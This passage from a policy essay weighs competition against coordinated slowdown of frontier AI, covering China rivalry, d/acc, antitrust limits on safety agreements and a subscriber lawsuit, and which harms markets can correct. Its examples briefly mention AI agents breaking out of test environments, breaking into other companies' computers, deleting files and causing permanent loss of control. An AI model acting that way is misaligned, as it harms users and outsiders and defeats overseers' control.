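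### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

An American rule can't slow a Chinese company. Suppose American companies stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept up their pace. With a lead of about three months, the Americans would fall behind before the halt ended, and American safety rules would then apply only to the second-best models. Fudenberg and Koh name Andreessen (2023), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) among those who have argued that if one side slows, its rival will press ahead.

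The best reply is that followers partly copy the leader, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leader stopped releasing models, and chip controls could slow them further. Neither effect is certain to last six months, so the argument still limits how long one country can slow down alone. It doesn't rule out a shorter delay, and it is a weak objection to a two-week safety test.

Cowen has also questioned what a delay would teach anyone. An article from CIRSD, a think tank, quotes him asking what would have happened if the world had suspended social media for six months in 2006 to consider its possible harms. People still disagree about those harms, so the pause would probably have taught them little. This is a good point about dangers that depend on how millions of people behave over many years, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It applies much less to an agent that breaks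 out of its test environment, because researchers can study that behavior in a laboratory before anyone else uses the model.

Aschenbrenner only partly supports the case for unconstrained competition. He valued an American lead partly because it would leave time for safety work. He also expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI in a national project, which is closer to the fourth arrangement than to the first.

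### Are many developers safer than one?

If one company or government controls the most powerful AI, everyone else depends on its good behaviour. With many developers, customers and citizens have alternatives, and no single mistake or abuse of power affects everybody. Clem Delangue argues in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that the industry needs competition rather than consolidation.

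In 2023, Vitalik Buterin added an argument about defence, which he called "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as more secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease, rather than slow technology in general. He argued that if defences improve quickly enough, society can live with many powerful AI systems, even if some are controlled by people who would misuse them.

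Dispersing AI also gives more people the chance to cause a disaster, and defence doesn't always keep up. A software company can send a security update to millions of computers in a day, but nobody could fit air filters to millions of buildings that quickly after criminals released a virus. Supporters can reply that governments should pay for the filters now. Governments should, but the need to build defences before dangerous abilities spread is also a reason to hold some abilities back in the meantime.

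Buterin shares some of these doubts. In the same 2023 essay, he worried that a balance between many AI developers might be unstable. By January 2025, he was proposing legal liability for AI and, if that proved too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Those controls would slow AI development far more than anything Amodei has suggested.

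Andreessen came closest to opposing every rule written specifically for AI, but he still relied on existing criminal law to deal with misuse and wanted governments to help use AI for defence.

The arguments also count against different arrangements:

| Argument | Common safety floor | Common speed limit | Single joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reward safety | Weak, as customers can't see much of what the tests cover | Moderate, as slower progress can delay safer products too | Strong, as customers can't switch |
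| Being first matters little | Weak | Mixed: there is less need for a limit, but it also costs less | Weak |
| Rules protect incumbents | Depends on who pays, who tests and whether open models can pass | Depends on the kind of limit | Strong |
| Foreign rivals will take the lead | Weak, if testing is quick | Strong, unless they join or the delay is short | Weak, as a joint project could be faster |
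| Many developers are safer | Weak, unless it shuts out open models | Moderate | Strong |

A speed limit could help or hurt incumbents. A limit that delays only the most capable models gives smaller companies time to catch up, while one that cuts every company's growth by the same percentage keeps the leaders ahead.

### May rivals agree to be careful?

Companies could agree on a floor or a speed limit without waiting for Congress, but American competition law treats the two very differently. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

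According to the law firm, AI companies have a good chance of prevailing under the rule of reason if they jointly pay for safety research while each decides its own timetable, but a court could see an agreement to slow down together as a plain limit on output.

A 1978 US Supreme Court case makes it harder for AI companies to defend a joint slowdown on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI companies that said racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

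Much useful cooperation carries little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing information about cyberattacks, which American regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Discussing release dates, training budgets and the pace of development is much riskier. An agreement not to develop a model further until it passes certain tests is somewhere in between. Placing outside evaluators in each company, the first step of Amodei's September plan, needs no agreement between competitors.

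Companies that cooperate on safety in these ways, for example by sharing a method for keeping agents inside a test environment, can still compete on price, speed and quality. Rivals already cooperate on security. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

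Safety cooperation can still harm competition if participants use it to keep others out. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. It also cites an analysis suggesting that Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations could violate the Sherman Act.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In their complaint, they deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google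 made illegal deal*).

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety.

The subscribers may struggle to prove their case. Public praise for an essay isn't obviously an agreement, and all four companies have gone on competing. The subscribers may also have to show that they would otherwise have had something better. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed a different consumer case over Google's search agreements because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements.

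Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan, a critic of big technology companies, also opposes special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

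Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued for regulating AI in advance instead, saying the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

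Guidance would help because the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety and offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. But guidance only describes what the government will do. Mondaq notes that private plaintiffs could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive.

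A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress haven't agreed on one among themselves. Competition law is therefore an argument against a limit that companies set privately, but it gives little reason to oppose one set by law. The European Union is trying something less formal. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU will bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities can help them pace development.

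### Which harms can rivalry correct?

Competition can correct a fault only if customers notice it and have time to react. Suppose a bank tries two AI systems on 10,000 payments each. If one makes a mistake once in every 1,000 payments and the other once in every 100, the bank will see about 10 mistakes from the first and 100 from the second, and can choose the better system the same day.

Suppose one developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1% chance. The second is ten times as dangerous, but there is about a 90% chance that neither will have caused one after ten years. In that case, customers would have no accidents to compare, and the more dangerous developer might well have the better product.

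| Harm | Example | Can rivalry correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible, to customers | A coding agent that deletes files | Yes, customers leave |
| Frequent but hard to see, to customers | Bad medical advice from a friendly chatbot | Only if someone tests the products and publishes the results |
| Visible, to outsiders | An agent that breaks into another company's computers | Rarely by itself, but liability can help |
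| Rare and irreversible, to outsiders | A pandemic from an engineered virus, or permanent loss of control over AI | No |

Government has little reason to set standards for the first kind of harm, and might easily make products worse by trying. For the second, published test results may be enough. The case for relying on general law alone is weakest for the last kind, because people can't learn from a disaster that leaves no chance to try again, and compensation is useless if the victims are dead or the company is bankrupt. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, comparing AI that rapidly improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Customers and courts would have no time to respond to such a process.

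Askell and colleagues hold that responsible development generally requires the risk of irreversible catastrophe to be very low. A company can meet that standard only by testing before a catastrophe happens, and competition gives it little reward for doing so. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are practically impossible can consistently prefer general law alone. But that position relies on an estimate of the danger, and customer satisfaction can't show that the estimate is right.
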